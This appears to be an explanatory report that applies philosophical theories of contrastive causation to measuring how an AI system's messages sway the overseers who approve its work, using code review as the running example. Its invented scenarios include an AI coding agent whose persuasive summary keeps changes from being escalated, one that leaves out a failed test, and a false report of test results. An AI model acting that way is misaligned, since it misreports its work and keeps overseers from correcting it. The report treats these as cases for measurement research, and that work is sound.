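# Contrastive causation and the choice of comparison in measuring an AI's influence on its overseers

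## What an influence claim compares with what

Contrastive causation is the idea that a causal claim compares two courses of events: one thing happening rather than another caused a second thing to happen rather than some alternative. Philosophers developed the idea to deal with puzzles about ordinary causes, such as smoking and theft. It also bears on the practical problem of measuring how much an AI system has influenced its overseers.

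An overseer is the person or system that decides whether to approve what an AI has done or proposes, reject it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise. Overseers often learn about the work from the AI's own summaries, explanations and answers, so the AI can affect the judgement that is supposed to keep it in check. Measuring that effect means comparing what the overseer decided with what the overseer would have decided had the AI behaved differently. The AI could have behaved differently in many ways, and the result depends on which one is used for the comparison.

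Code review is an everyday case. AI coding agents now write software changes and submit them as pull requests, which a reviewer has to accept before the changes join the main program. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI-written change while doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a change written by a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in repositories that took changes from both people and AI agents, AI agents were the only reviewers of 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests that got any review.

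### Four places

The claim "the AI caused the overseer to approve the change rather than reject it, by sending this message rather than another" has four places to fill: the actual act (the message the AI sent), the alternative act (some other message, or none), the actual decision (approval) and the alternative decision (rejection). The two alternatives, which follow "rather than", are called contrasts. The alternative act is the baseline against which one measures influence, and the alternative decision is the effect contrast. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer holds that causation itself has these four places, but one can use the form for measurement without taking a view on that.

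Everyday speech usually drops both contrasts. This is often harmless, but sometimes whether a claim is true depends on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives one example for the effect and one for the cause. Adam's hunger caused him to eat the apple rather than toss it aside, but it did not cause him to eat the apple rather than the pear. Paul's smoking a pack a day rather than nothing is a cause of his lung cancer, but his smoking one pack rather than two is not. The 2003 version of the entry reports a stronger conclusion that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock drew from a similar case. Moderate smoking causes lung cancer relative to abstaining but prevents it relative to heavy smoking, so Hitchcock held that it has no causal relevance to cancer until one names the alternative.

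An AI's messages behave in the same way, as an invented example will show. An AI agent has written a change to a program, and an overseer has to decide what to do with it. The AI sends a persuasive summary of its work. It might instead have sent nothing, or the plain test report that it usually sends; or a different assistant, brought in as a reference, might have sent a list of the change's flaws. Suppose that, over many reviews of comparable changes, the overseer's decisions would come out with these probabilities:

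| What the overseer receives | Approve | Reject | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's persuasive summary | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| No message | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The AI's usual test report | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A reference assistant's list of flaws | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The summary raised the chance of approval by 30 percentage points compared with silence (0.80 − 0.50), by 10 points compared with the usual test report, and by 50 points compared with the reference assistant's list of flaws. The summary, the code and the overseer are the same in all three comparisons. Someone could therefore quote the 10 to make the AI look harmless or the 50 to raise an alarm, and the arithmetic would be correct either way.

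The test report raises approval by 20 points relative to silence but lowers it by 10 points relative to the summary, an example of Hitchcock's reversal of sign.

*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) compares a vague causal question to the one in Douglas Adams's novel whose answer is 42, which is exact but which nobody knows how to use. The paper recommends first stating the population, the actions compared and the outcome. For example, a researcher would ask how semaglutide, compared with an older therapy, affects the risk of cardiovascular disease among people with diabetes, rather than asking for "the effect of semaglutide". In the example here, the population is a set of overseers and code changes, the actions are two messages, and the outcome is the decision. The phrase "the AI's influence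 on its overseers" leaves at least one of the actions unspecified.

### What the probabilities have to mean

The subtraction above assumes that each row of the table gives what would happen if the overseer received that message, other things being equal.

The relation here is counterfactual dependence, which holds when the effect would have been different had the cause been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973 and later adapted it to effects that are a matter of chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in the later version, an effect depends on a cause if the chance of the effect would have been much lower without the cause. This version suits the overseer's approval, since even a silent AI gets half of its changes through. But the phrase "without the cause" implies a baseline.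 Lewis asked his readers to imagine the cause removed completely, with nothing similar in its place. For the summary, that means a comparison with silence, which gives the figure of 30.

A structural causal model turns such claims into something one can calculate. It is a set of variables and equations that states how each variable responds when someone sets the others to chosen values. The example needs three main variables: the code change S, the message M and the decision D. A fourth, U, stands for everything else that bears on the decision, such as the overseer's workload or mood that day. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which applies these models to AI agents, puts all the randomness into outside variables of this sort, so that the equations themselves are deterministic. The equation for the decision is then

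D := f(S, M, U)

where the sign ":=" marks a direction. Changing the message can change the decision, but changing the decision afterwards does nothing to the message.

In a diagram of the model, one arrow runs from the code change to the message, because the AI writes about the code it has produced. Another runs from the code change to the decision, because the overseer also reads the code. A third runs from the message to the decision. This third arrow is the influence to be measured, and the other two confound the measurement. If an AI sends glowing summaries mostly when its code is good, overseers will approve code with glowing summaries more often, even if they never read the summaries.

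An intervention removes that problem. One sets the message to a chosen value, deletes the arrow that runs into it from the code change, and leaves every other equation alone. The usual notation for this is do(M = m). *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the same operation to ask who was responsible for an outcome that a person and an AI produced together. The influence of the summary on approval, relative to a baseline b, is then

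P(D = approve | do(M = summary)) − P(D = approve | do(M = b))

and each row of the table gives probabilities under an intervention of this kind. An experimenter who assigns messages to reviewers at random carries out the intervention in practice.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five AI coding agents. Reviewers merged 82.6% of those from OpenAI Codex and 43.0% of those from GitHub Copilot. Codex often used headings and lists to describe its work, while Copilot wrote at length and included many blocks of code. This difference in presentation can't be assumed to explain the gap of nearly 40 points, because Codex also tended to make smaller changes, and the agents may have worked on different kinds of task in projects with different habits. The paper accordingly makes no causal claim. It reports the share of requests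 approved among those that came with a certain style of message, whereas the formula requires the share that would be approved if the same requests had come with another style.

The baseline can be a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, rather than a single message. *Human Control* (2023) starts with a model that has no equations for the AI's decisions. Choosing a policy supplies those equations and makes the model an ordinary structural causal model. In the running example, a policy might be to send the test report with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, whatever the code. The chance of approval under this policy is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68, and the summary raises it by 12 percentage points. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts how researchers have since used causal models that include decisions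 to define honesty, deception and manipulation by an AI.

### The other "rather than"

So far the outcome has been approval as against anything else. That lumps rejection and escalation together, which is a legitimate choice. (*Causation and contrast classes*, a philosophical paper, allows a whole class of alternatives on either side of a causal claim.) The lumping hides a good deal, though. Here is what the summary does to each of the three decisions, in percentage points:

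| Baseline | Approve | Reject | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | +30 | −5 | −25 |
| The AI's usual test report | +10 | −15 | +5 |
| The reference assistant's list of flaws | +50 | −55 | +5 |

Against silence, 25 of the 30 points come out of escalation. Left to read the code alone, the overseer would seldom have turned the change down; what the summary mostly does is to keep a second reviewer from seeing it. Against the list of flaws, the whole gain comes out of rejections, and escalation even becomes slightly more common. (These are net changes. The table does not show which individual reviews moved, or whether some moved in the opposite direction.)

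The claim that the summary caused the overseer to approve rather than reject is strong when the baseline is the reference assistant and weak when the baseline is silence. A company worried that its senior engineers are being cut out of decisions should compare approval with escalation, and will find the result more alarming when the baseline is silence. A company worried about bad code getting past a reviewer who would otherwise have stopped it should compare approval with rejection.

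Another way to bring in the effect contrast can change the order of the baselines. The philosopher Peter Lipton suggested that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the supposition that either P or Q happened. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) works out this proposal for structural models. Applied to probabilities, it means setting escalations aside and calculating the share of the remaining reviews that end in approval. After the summary, that share is 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%. It is 83% after silence, 78% after the test report and 33% after the list of flaws. The summary's advantage is therefore about 11 points over silence and 16 over the test report, compared with 30 and 10 on plain approval. If escalation is the contrast instead, and rejections are set aside, the approval share after the summary is 29 points higher than after silence and 3 points lower than after the test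 report.

Part of any gap between these shares may come from a change in which cases remain rather than from overseers changing their minds, because the reviews that end without escalation after a summary are probably not the same ones that end that way after silence. The plain table of differences does not have this weakness, so it is the better place to start.

Experiments often fix the effect contrast by design. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 participants accept or reject real code changes while seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants agreed with a bare recommendation 66.67% of the time, and with one that included reasons 89.22% of the time. When explanations also appeared inside the code, agreement was 77.45%. Only the difference between the first two conditions was statistically significant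 after correction for multiple comparisons, and because of a fault in how the software assigned tasks, particular code changes may account for some of that difference.

Taken at face value, giving reasons raised agreement by about 23 points compared with giving the recommendation alone. The study had no group that reviewed the code without the AI, so it did not measure the effect of the recommendation compared with no recommendation. Participants also could not escalate, so those who would have asked a colleague had to either agree or disagree. If reasons mainly work by settling that kind of doubt, a test with only those two options would record the effect as a change from disagreement to agreement.

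### Whether, how much, and whether it was improper

People who argue about an AI's influence on its overseers are often arguing about different questions. One is whether there was any influence at all, which means asking whether, given the two contrasts, the decision or its probability would have been different. If any difference counts, the AI had influence in the running example for every baseline. Lewis's version for chances requires that the probability would have been *much* less, and it is open to dispute whether a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 is large enough.

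An AI's summary can influence an overseer even when the difference in approval is zero. Suppose a colleague had an equally enthusiastic comment ready and held it back only because the summary had already arrived. Approval would have been 0.80 without the summary too, but the overseer read and followed the summary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the classic case of this kind, in which one assassin shoots a dictator and a second, seeing the trigger pulled, does not shoot. The first assassin caused the death, although it would have happened anyway. Averages can also hide influence. A summary that wins over inexperienced reviewers and irritates senior ones to the same degree leaves the overall approval rate unchanged.

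Measuring the size of an influence requires a scale as well as a baseline. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) treats differences and ratios as competing measures of the same effect. On the ratio scale, the summary makes approval 1.6 times as likely as silence does, 1.14 times as likely as the test report does, and 2.67 times as likely as the list of flaws does. These comparisons fall in the same order as before, but the two scales can order other cases differently, since a rise from 1% to 5% is only 4 points but a fivefold increase. The rest of this report uses percentage points because they are easier to convert into numbers of decisions. On either scale, the figure describes a population of reviews. Nobody can observe the same review both with and without the summary, and the group figures usually give only bounds on the summary's influence on a single approval.

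Harm is also measured by comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of an AI's decision relative to a baseline decision, so the amount of harm is undefined until someone chooses the baseline.

A difference in approval rates can't measure whether the influence was improper. In the example, the list of flaws lowers approval by 20 points relative to silence, and the test report raises it by 20. If the flaws are real and the tests are sound, an overseer would want both from an assistant, and an AI that never changed a decision would be useless to consult. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person is able to weigh, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people judge and often hides the influencer's aims. These differ in their means, which have to be examined separately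 from the size of the effect. A false statement about test results would still be false if it swayed only one review in a thousand, a difference of a tenth of a point in approvals.

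## Contrastive theories of causation and their critics

Philosophers disagree about whether causation itself is a four-place relation, which holds between a cause, an effect and an alternative to each. Much of the disagreement concerns who or what determines the alternatives, a question that anyone measuring an AI's influence also has to settle.

### From explanation to causation

Contrasts came into philosophy through the study of explanation. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, imagines people asking why John kissed Mary. If they stress "kissed", they want to know why he didn't just wave goodnight, and a good answer might be that John is bold. If they stress "Mary", they want to know why he chose her over someone else, and his boldness doesn't explain that. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on why-questions of this kind. A few years earlier, Fred Dretske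 had concluded from such differences in stress that Mary's *kissing* John and Mary's kissing *John* are two different items, which can have different causes.

Treating causation itself as contrastive goes further than treating explanation that way. An explanation naturally depends on what the listener wanted to know, but a spark seems to cause a fire whether or not anybody asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to build contrasts into causation. Van Fraassen's work suggests a contrast on the effect alone, so that c causes e rather than e*. Hitchcock's work on probability and causation, the source of the moderate smoking example, suggests a contrast on the cause alone, so that c rather than c* causes e. Schaffer's account has a contrast on both the cause and the effect.

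Causal chains give a reason to include a contrast for both the cause and the effect. In a row of dominoes, the second domino's fall is an effect of the first's and a cause of the third's, so it needs the same form in both roles. If the first domino's falling rather than standing causes the second to fall rather than stand, then the second's falling rather than standing can serve as the cause in the claim about the third. If only causes or only effects had contrasts, the second domino's fall would have a contrast in one claim but not in the other.

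### The rough test, applied to a train

Schaffer defended the four-place view in *Contrastive Causation* (2005). Causation, he argued, has the form

c rather than C* causes e rather than E*

where c and e are events that happened, and C* and E* are sets of alternatives that did not. With a single alternative on each side, the rough truth condition is this:

c rather than c* causes e rather than e* if and only if, had c* occurred, e* would have occurred.

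Lewis asked what would have happened without c. Schaffer puts a named event in its place and looks for a named outcome.

One of his examples is a railway switch with three settings. "Express" sends the train quickly to the station, "local" sends it there slowly, and "broken" sends it off the rails. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive, slowly. Did setting the switch to local cause them to arrive? The rough test gives four answers:

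| The switch went to local rather than to ... | Caused arrival rather than derailment? | Caused slow rather than quick arrival? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Yes | No |
| Express | No | Yes |

The top right answer is "no" because a train on the broken track would not have arrived quickly either. The switch was set once and the train arrived once, so Schaffer takes the pattern of answers as evidence that the "rather than" clauses are part of what makes a causal claim true or false.

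He also has a more general argument. The philosopher James Woodward, whose theory treats causes as ways to change their effects, pointed out that changing a cause always means changing it to something in particular, and that what happens to the effect depends on what the cause is changed to. The same holds in a structural causal model, where calculating the result of do(M = m) requires a value for m.

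*Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) lists five paradoxes that Schaffer thought the four-place form would solve. Those about absences, emphasis and transitivity best show how the contrasts work.

### Absences and emphasis

Suppose a gardener fails to water some flowers, and they wilt. The failure seems to have caused the wilting, but it is hard to see how an absence could have effects. Some philosophers concluded that causes are facts rather than events, and others that absences never cause anything. Schaffer instead identifies the cause with an ordinary event, whatever the gardener was doing at the time, and treats the missing act as its contrast. If the gardener was watching television, then his watching television rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than bloom.

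This treatment suits an AI's omissions. Suppose the persuasive summary in the running example leaves out a failed test. The omission is the AI's sending this summary rather than one that mentioned the failure, not a second event alongside the summary. Its influence is the difference between the decisions the overseer would make on reading each version. None of the baselines in the running example would measure this influence, because silence, the usual test report and the list of flaws all differ from the summary in many other ways.

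*The Absent Relata Problem* defends the view that absences can be causes, taking talk of absences to refer loosely to actual states of affairs. But it rejects the idea, which it attributes to Schaffer, that the causing is really done by what would have happened if the missing thing had been there.

Emphasis can also change what a causal claim means. *A Defense of the Contrastive Theory of Causation* (Céspedes 2015) discusses the example "Susan stealing the bicycle caused her arrest." With the stress on *stealing*, it means that stealing the bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest, which is true if the police would not have arrested her for buying it. With the stress on *bicycle*, it means that stealing the bicycle rather than something else caused her arrest, which is false if they would also have arrested her for stealing skis.

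Yet Susan committed only one theft. Dretske would say that changing the stress picks out a different item, which is a lot to conclude from a change in tone of voice. Donald Davidson, who thought causation holds between events however they are described, attributed such differences to explanation. On Schaffer's view, there is one theft and one arrest, and the stress indicates which contrast to use.

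### The dog and the bomb

People usually treat causation as transitive. If the spark caused the fire and the fire caused the damage, they conclude that the spark caused the damage. A story by Michael McDermott seems to be a counterexample.

A terrorist is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites the finger off. He presses the button with his left forefinger instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left forefinger, and that press caused the explosion. But hardly anyone would say the bite caused the explosion, since the bomb would have gone off anyway.

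Schaffer argues that the contrast for the middle event changes without anyone noticing. If the dog had only barked, the terrorist would have used his right forefinger, so the bite caused him to press with his left forefinger *rather than his right*. But the bomb exploded rather than staying intact because he pressed with his left forefinger *rather than walking away*.

The two links do not form a causal chain, because no single middle contrast makes both of them true. If the contrast is "rather than the right", the link to the explosion fails, because the bomb goes off whichever finger he uses. If it is "rather than walking away", the link from the dog fails, because a barking dog would not have made him walk away.

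Schaffer therefore replaces transitivity with what he calls differential transitivity. Two causal claims combine into one as long as the middle event has the same contrast in both. Suppose that c rather than c* causes d rather than d*. If d, again as opposed to d*, causes e rather than e*, it follows that e rather than e* happened because of c rather than c*.

He gives a version of the story in which the chain does hold. In this version, the dog was supposed to bite off the terrorist's head but only nipped off a finger. Nipping off the finger rather than biting off the head caused the terrorist to press with his left forefinger rather than die. Pressing rather than dying caused the explosion rather than an intact bomb. It seems right here that nipping off the finger rather than biting off the head caused the explosion.

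Under the rough truth condition, the principle needs two counterfactuals, "had c* occurred, d* would have" and "had d* occurred, e* would have", to imply a third, "had c* occurred, e* would have". They do in a structural causal model where the cause affects the effect only through the middle event, but the inference can fail when there is a second route, as in another case reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so survives. Had the boulder stayed put, the hiker would not have ducked, and had he not ducked, he would have died. But had the boulder stayed put, he would not have died. A defender of Schaffer can answer that "not ducking" covers two alternatives here, walking along a quiet path and standing upright in front of a boulder, so the middle contrast has shifted again. This saves the principle, but it requires describing contrasts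 more fully than people normally do.

An investigator can make the same mistake when combining two findings about overseers. Suppose one experiment shows that a persuasive summary rather than a test report leads reviewers to skim a change rather than read it line by line. Another shows that skimming a change rather than leaving it unopened leads reviewers to approve it rather than escalate it. Together, these findings don't establish whether the summary rather than the test report leads to approval rather than escalation. To establish that, the second experiment would have to compare skimming with reading line by line.

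### When the alternatives disagree

When people make causal claims, they seldom have exactly one alternative in mind. They say that the summary got the change approved, and if pressed they add "rather than otherwise". In *Causation and contrast classes* (2008), Robert Northcott concludes that a causal claim with several alternatives is well defined only in uniform cases, where either all the alternatives to the cause would have led to one of the alternatives to the effect, or none would.

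His example is a defence minister whose taking office leads to a higher budget. The claim is true if every other possible minister would have ended up with less than a billion dollars. If some would have and some would not, it is neither true nor false until one says which ministers one means. (Schaffer adds a requirement that Northcott drops, namely that each alternative outcome should result from some alternative cause. Northcott sees no harm in including a budget figure that no possible minister would have obtained.)

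Weber and De Bal illustrate this point with guinea pigs. An animal with the gene pair BB or Bb is black, and one with bb is white. We can simply say that having bb caused a white guinea pig to be white, because either of the other pairs would have made it black. But it is confusing to say that having BB caused a black guinea pig to be black, because it would have been white with bb but still black with Bb.

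In one review from the running example, the overseer approved the change after reading the summary. We can assume, unrealistically, that we also know what the overseer would have done in the other cases: escalated the change with no message, approved it with the usual test report, and rejected it with the list of flaws. Did the summary, rather than otherwise, cause the overseer to approve, rather than otherwise? By Northcott's rule the question has no answer, because one alternative leads to approval and the other two do not. The answer is yes if the test report is excluded from the alternatives, and no if it is the only alternative.

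Northcott considers only cases without chance, remarking that in other cases the answer would presumably depend on the relative probabilities. One natural way to extend his rule is to ask whether the summary moves a probability in the same direction against every baseline. The summary raises the probability of approval to 0.80, from 0.50, 0.70 or 0.30 depending on the baseline, and lowers the probability of rejection to 0.05, from 0.10, 0.20 or 0.60. But the probability of escalation after the summary is 0.15, which is lower than the 0.40 after silence and higher than the 0.10 after either the test report or the list of flaws. "The summary makes escalation less likely" is therefore not well defined without a stated baseline, although it sounds no vaguer than the same sentence about rejection.

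Averaging over the alternatives requires weighting them, and the weights determine whether the summary counts as raising or lowering the chance of escalation. If all three alternatives count equally, the average chance is 0.20, and the summary lowers it by 5 percentage points. If the baseline is the policy of sending the test report nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, the average is 0.13, and the summary raises it by 2 percentage points.

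### A relation between two things after all?

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, accept that causes make a difference but deny that causation is therefore a four-place relation. They hold that it relates only a cause and an effect, and that whether one event causes another does not depend on what speakers have in mind. Roughly, c causes e when both happened and at least one relevant alteration of c, had it occurred instead, would have led to something significantly different from e.

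Their term for what Schaffer calls a contrast is "alteration". Their account differs from his in the words "at least one" and "relevant". The speaker doesn't select an alternative, because the claim covers all the relevant ones, and the circumstances determine which those are. Removing the cause completely is always relevant, and so is anything in between. If an assassin puts 10 milligrams of poison in a cup of coffee, the relevant alterations include 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams and none. General human norms add others. A gardener with a contract to water the flowers has a reason to water them, so his doing so is relevant. The Queen of England has no such reason, which is why nobody blames the wilting on her. Schaffer has to say that her reigning rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than bloom, and that people resist this claim only because it is far-fetched to suppose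 that she would water them.

Montminy and Russo apply this account to the dog-bite story. In the original version, nothing suggests that the dog might have bitten off the terrorist's head, and with a normal dog that possibility is too remote to be relevant. Without the bite, the terrorist would have pressed the button with his right forefinger, and no other relevant alteration would have prevented the explosion either. So the bite is not a cause of the explosion, even though it caused the left-handed press and the left-handed press caused the explosion. Montminy and Russo accept this as a genuine failure of transitivity and see no need to repair it.

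Schaffer also offered a version in which the dog was supposed to go for the head, as the same kind of case with a different contrast. Montminy and Russo reply that he has changed the facts. In the new story a fatal bite is a near possibility, so it becomes a relevant alteration, and the nip is a cause of the explosion. A theory on which circumstances fix the alternatives predicts this result. To show that conversation matters, Schaffer would have to keep the dog as it was and change only what people are talking about.

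They add that transitivity belongs to a different idea of causation, in which a cause passes something like energy to its effect. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* similarly argues that puzzles about transitivity and emphasis come from confusing a concept of cause that covers every contributing factor with one that picks out the factors people find relevant.

The critics' best argument against Schaffer is a poisoning case. An assassin considers putting 10 milligrams of poison in a man's coffee but uses 5. Either dose would have killed him. Suppose that people discussing the death are considering only the larger dose as an alternative, and one of them has just said how nice it would be if the victim were still alive. On Schaffer's view, it should then be true to say that the 5 milligrams were not a cause of his death, but nobody would be tempted to say that. Similarly, if an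 AI picks one of two equally persuasive summaries, mentioning the one it discarded does not mean that the one it sent had no influence.

Schaffer's best evidence is that people deny some causal claims outright. Forest rangers investigating a fire will say that lightning caused it and oxygen did not. His opponents usually answer that oxygen did cause the fire, but that saying so is irrelevant. But an irrelevant truth doesn't sound false. Schaffer gives the example of Kierkegaard's madman, who keeps repeating that the earth is round. His listeners may think he is mad, but they don't deny that the earth is round.

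Montminy and Russo have two answers. First, the rangers are denying that oxygen was *the* cause, and would probably accept that it was *a* cause. Second, stress can make a true sentence sound false even where nobody suspects hidden contrasts. A listener who hears "in the UK, driving on the right *at noon* is illegal" will want to correct the suggestion that the time matters, since it is illegal at any hour. That seems a good explanation of the cases with stress. It works less well for the railway switch, where Schaffer spells out the alternatives and the answers still change. For that case, Montminy and Russo argue that a derailment was either a real possibility or a remote one, and that once the facts are settled, speakers who know them will agree.

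Schaffer also admits a gap in his theory. If conversation supplies the contrasts, it has to supply one set for the cause and another for the effect, and he doesn't know how. Linguists already suppose that speakers keep track of the question they are trying to answer, and a question comes with alternatives. But one question need not provide alternatives for both the cause and the effect, and sometimes it provides neither. If a king has eaten soup and died, people who wonder whether the two are connected aren't asking what else he might have eaten. Schaffer tentatively suggests that every causal claim raises the double question "What happened, and why?", but he has no independent evidence for this.

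If we extend Montminy and Russo's condition to chances, we can apply it to the running example. Silence removes the message completely, so it is always a relevant alteration. If the drop from 0.80 to 0.50 is significant, then the summary is a cause of approval, and a company cannot refute this by pointing out that the usual test report would have done nearly as well. But the condition is a yes-or-no test of whether at least one relevant alternative makes a significant difference, so it cannot determine whether to report 30 points, 10 or 50.

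### What would have happened instead

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen objects instead to the view that causal claims about single events need contrasts, such as the claim that one woman's theft caused her arrest. When he made this objection in 2012, he accepted that explanations need contrasts and that general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, may need them too. Steglich-Petersen (2016), in *A Reply to Céspedes’ Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, restates the argument. Schaffer's test replaces the cause with the chosen alternative, however unlikely, and looks at the result, so it makes no difference what would really have happened without the cause. Steglich-Petersen thinks that it does make a difference, and offers a pair of sentences about Susan to show it. The first is that her stealing the bicycle, as opposed to buying it, caused her arrest. The second is that if she had not stolen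 the bicycle, she would have stolen the skis, not bought the bicycle.

He hears the sentences as contradicting each other. If they do, then "A rather than A* caused B" implies that A* would have happened without A, and Schaffer's truth condition does not require that.

Céspedes makes three objections. The sentences contradict each other only if one already accepts that implication, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The implication is also false. Suppose that Susan is a kleptomaniac with an urge to steal large items, who would have taken something else if not the bicycle. It is still true, he says, that stealing the bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest. Lastly, what she would have done instead may affect whether the claim is a suitable thing to say in a given conversation without affecting whether it is true. (He also describes a Susan who steals a bicycle because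 she needs one for a race on which she has bet her apartment, and who would otherwise have bought one. That case is less help, since the story also has her unable to afford it.)

The charge of circularity is the weakest of these, and Steglich-Petersen refutes it. Philosophers reject the definition of knowledge as justified true belief because of Edmund Gettier's examples, in which someone has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know. The judgement that the person doesn't know can also be right only if the definition is wrong, but people reach it by considering the example, without first rejecting the definition. On the kleptomaniac, Steglich-Petersen replies that Céspedes states a verdict without arguing for it. On suitability, he says that his claim was about truth and that the distinction doesn't affect it.

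They do agree on part of the kleptomaniac case. Both are willing to say that stealing the bicycle in particular did not cause the arrest, because Susan would have stolen something else and the police would have arrested her for that. Montminy and Russo's condition implies that it did, since stealing nothing at all is always a relevant alteration. Critics who agree that causation is a two-place relation can therefore still disagree about this case.

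Steglich-Petersen concedes at the end that his argument is not enough by itself, because it rests on intuitions that Céspedes doesn't share. He also relies on a positive proposal from 2012, which interprets "rather than" sentences while keeping causation a two-place relation. He says it has many of the same advantages as contrastive theories.

Céspedes has the better case when the aim is measurement. A trial that compares a drug with a placebo measures the drug's effect relative to the placebo, even if the patients would not otherwise have taken one. Likewise, the 30-point difference between the summary and silence describes how overseers respond, even if the AI would never have stayed silent. Steglich-Petersen's question becomes important when we want to know the effect of the AI's choice on a particular occasion. If the AI would otherwise have sent an equally persuasive summary, a comparison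 with silence does not show what difference its choice made.

### Where the alternatives come from

Theories on which a cause makes a difference need alternatives to compare with what happened, while theories that treat causation as a transfer of energy do not. Among difference-making theories, contrastivists and their critics are closer than their labels suggest. Montminy and Russo call their own account contrastive in the broad sense. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, observes that even Lewis, who kept contrasts out of the meaning of causal claims, let them help decide which possible course of events to compare with the actual one. Northcott adds that once the contrasts are specified, the truth of a causal claim is as objective as the counterfactuals behind it.

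These accounts differ over what determines the alternatives. Schaffer thinks the conversation does, except in court, where he thinks the law supplies lawful conduct as the alternative. Montminy and Russo appeal to the circumstances and general norms, and Steglich-Petersen to what would in fact have happened. Suppose an AI sends a glowing summary when its contract calls for a plain test report, and would otherwise have sent a different glowing summary. Its auditors are discussing a reference assistant that lists flaws. Schaffer would compare the AI's summary with that list. Montminy and Russo would allow both the test report and silence as alternatives. Steglich-Petersen would compare the summary with the one the AI would otherwise have sent, and might find no difference.

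## How norms and legal standards pick the alternative

If people may compare an act with any alternative they like, they can count almost any act as a cause of almost any outcome, or clear it of causing one. A contrastive theory therefore needs a rule for which alternatives are admissible. One common proposal is to use norms, comparing the act with what normally happens or what should have happened.

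In a talk called *Contrastive Causation*, like Schaffer's paper, the philosopher Julian Reiss argues that such a rule is needed. In his example, he ate a full English breakfast this morning and is now giving a talk. Hardly anyone would say that the breakfast caused the talk. But if he had eaten poisoned porridge instead, there would have been no talk. So by Schaffer's rough test, eating the English breakfast rather than the poisoned porridge caused him to give the talk rather than miss it. Reiss calls this the problem of spurious preventers.

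An auditor could likewise manipulate the measured influence of an AI's message by choosing what to compare it with. If the alternative is a garbled file that makes overseers reject a change at once, any readable message greatly raises the chance of approval. The measured influence falls to zero if the alternative is an equally persuasive message in different words.

Reiss agrees that contrasts clarify ambiguous claims, such as those about stolen bicycles. He argues that in most other cases they help only if the context determines which contrasts are admissible. By context he means the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people in the situation, and the assumptions and normative commitments of whoever is analysing it. Once the context has fixed the alternatives, he sees no need to mention them, so he treats causation as a relation between a cause, an effect and a context.

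Schaffer could reply that the breakfast claim is true when someone spells out both contrasts, and merely too odd to be worth making. He takes the same view of the claim that the Queen's reigning caused the flowers to wilt. That reply saves the theory, but it doesn't help an auditor exclude comparisons that are true but useless. Céspedes and Baumann (2022), in *Contextual Causal Dependence and Causal Contrastivism*, accept that the context, including norms, has to select the alternatives and order them by relevance, but they deny that this makes naming the alternatives redundant. They are right, at least for measurement, because two auditors can use the word "influence" while assuming different contexts, and their readers will notice only if each auditor names the baseline.

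### What normally happens

The need for a rule is especially clear with omissions, because there are so many of them. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, imagines that Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of the plant, didn't water it either. If either of them had watered it, it would have lived. On the commonsense view, only Barry's omission caused the plant's death. A theory that relies on counterfactual dependence alone implies that both omissions did, and a theory that rejects causation by omission altogether implies that neither did.

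Lewis answered that there are many such causes and that people don't bother to mention most of them. McGrath replies that Alice would not just leave Carlos out of the story. If asked, she would sincerely deny that his not watering the plant caused its death.

Barry's omission seems to be special because he was supposed to water the plant, rather than because he was the person most likely to do it. McGrath tests the second explanation with Larry, a habitual liar who promises to water plants because he enjoys seeing them die. Larry was never going to water this one. The person most likely to save it was a neighbour who nearly walked past the window and would have noticed it drooping. Larry's omission still seems to be a cause of the plant's death, and the neighbour's doesn't.

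McGrath gave her definition in a later paper, which Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) quote in *Cause by Omission and Norm*. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

An omission causes an event if and only if both occur and the omitted act is a normal would-be preventer of the event.

A would-be preventer is an act that would have prevented the event if someone had performed it. If omitting such an act counts as a cause exactly when the act is normal for that person, then the gardener's failure to water the flowers is a cause of their wilting and the Queen's is not, because watering them is normal for him and not for her.

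Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, apply the same idea to acts as well as omissions. They suggest that people place events on a scale from normal to abnormal, based on both how often they happen and whether they ought to. When something abnormal happens, people think about what would have followed from something more normal, but they seldom imagine something stranger in place of a normal event.

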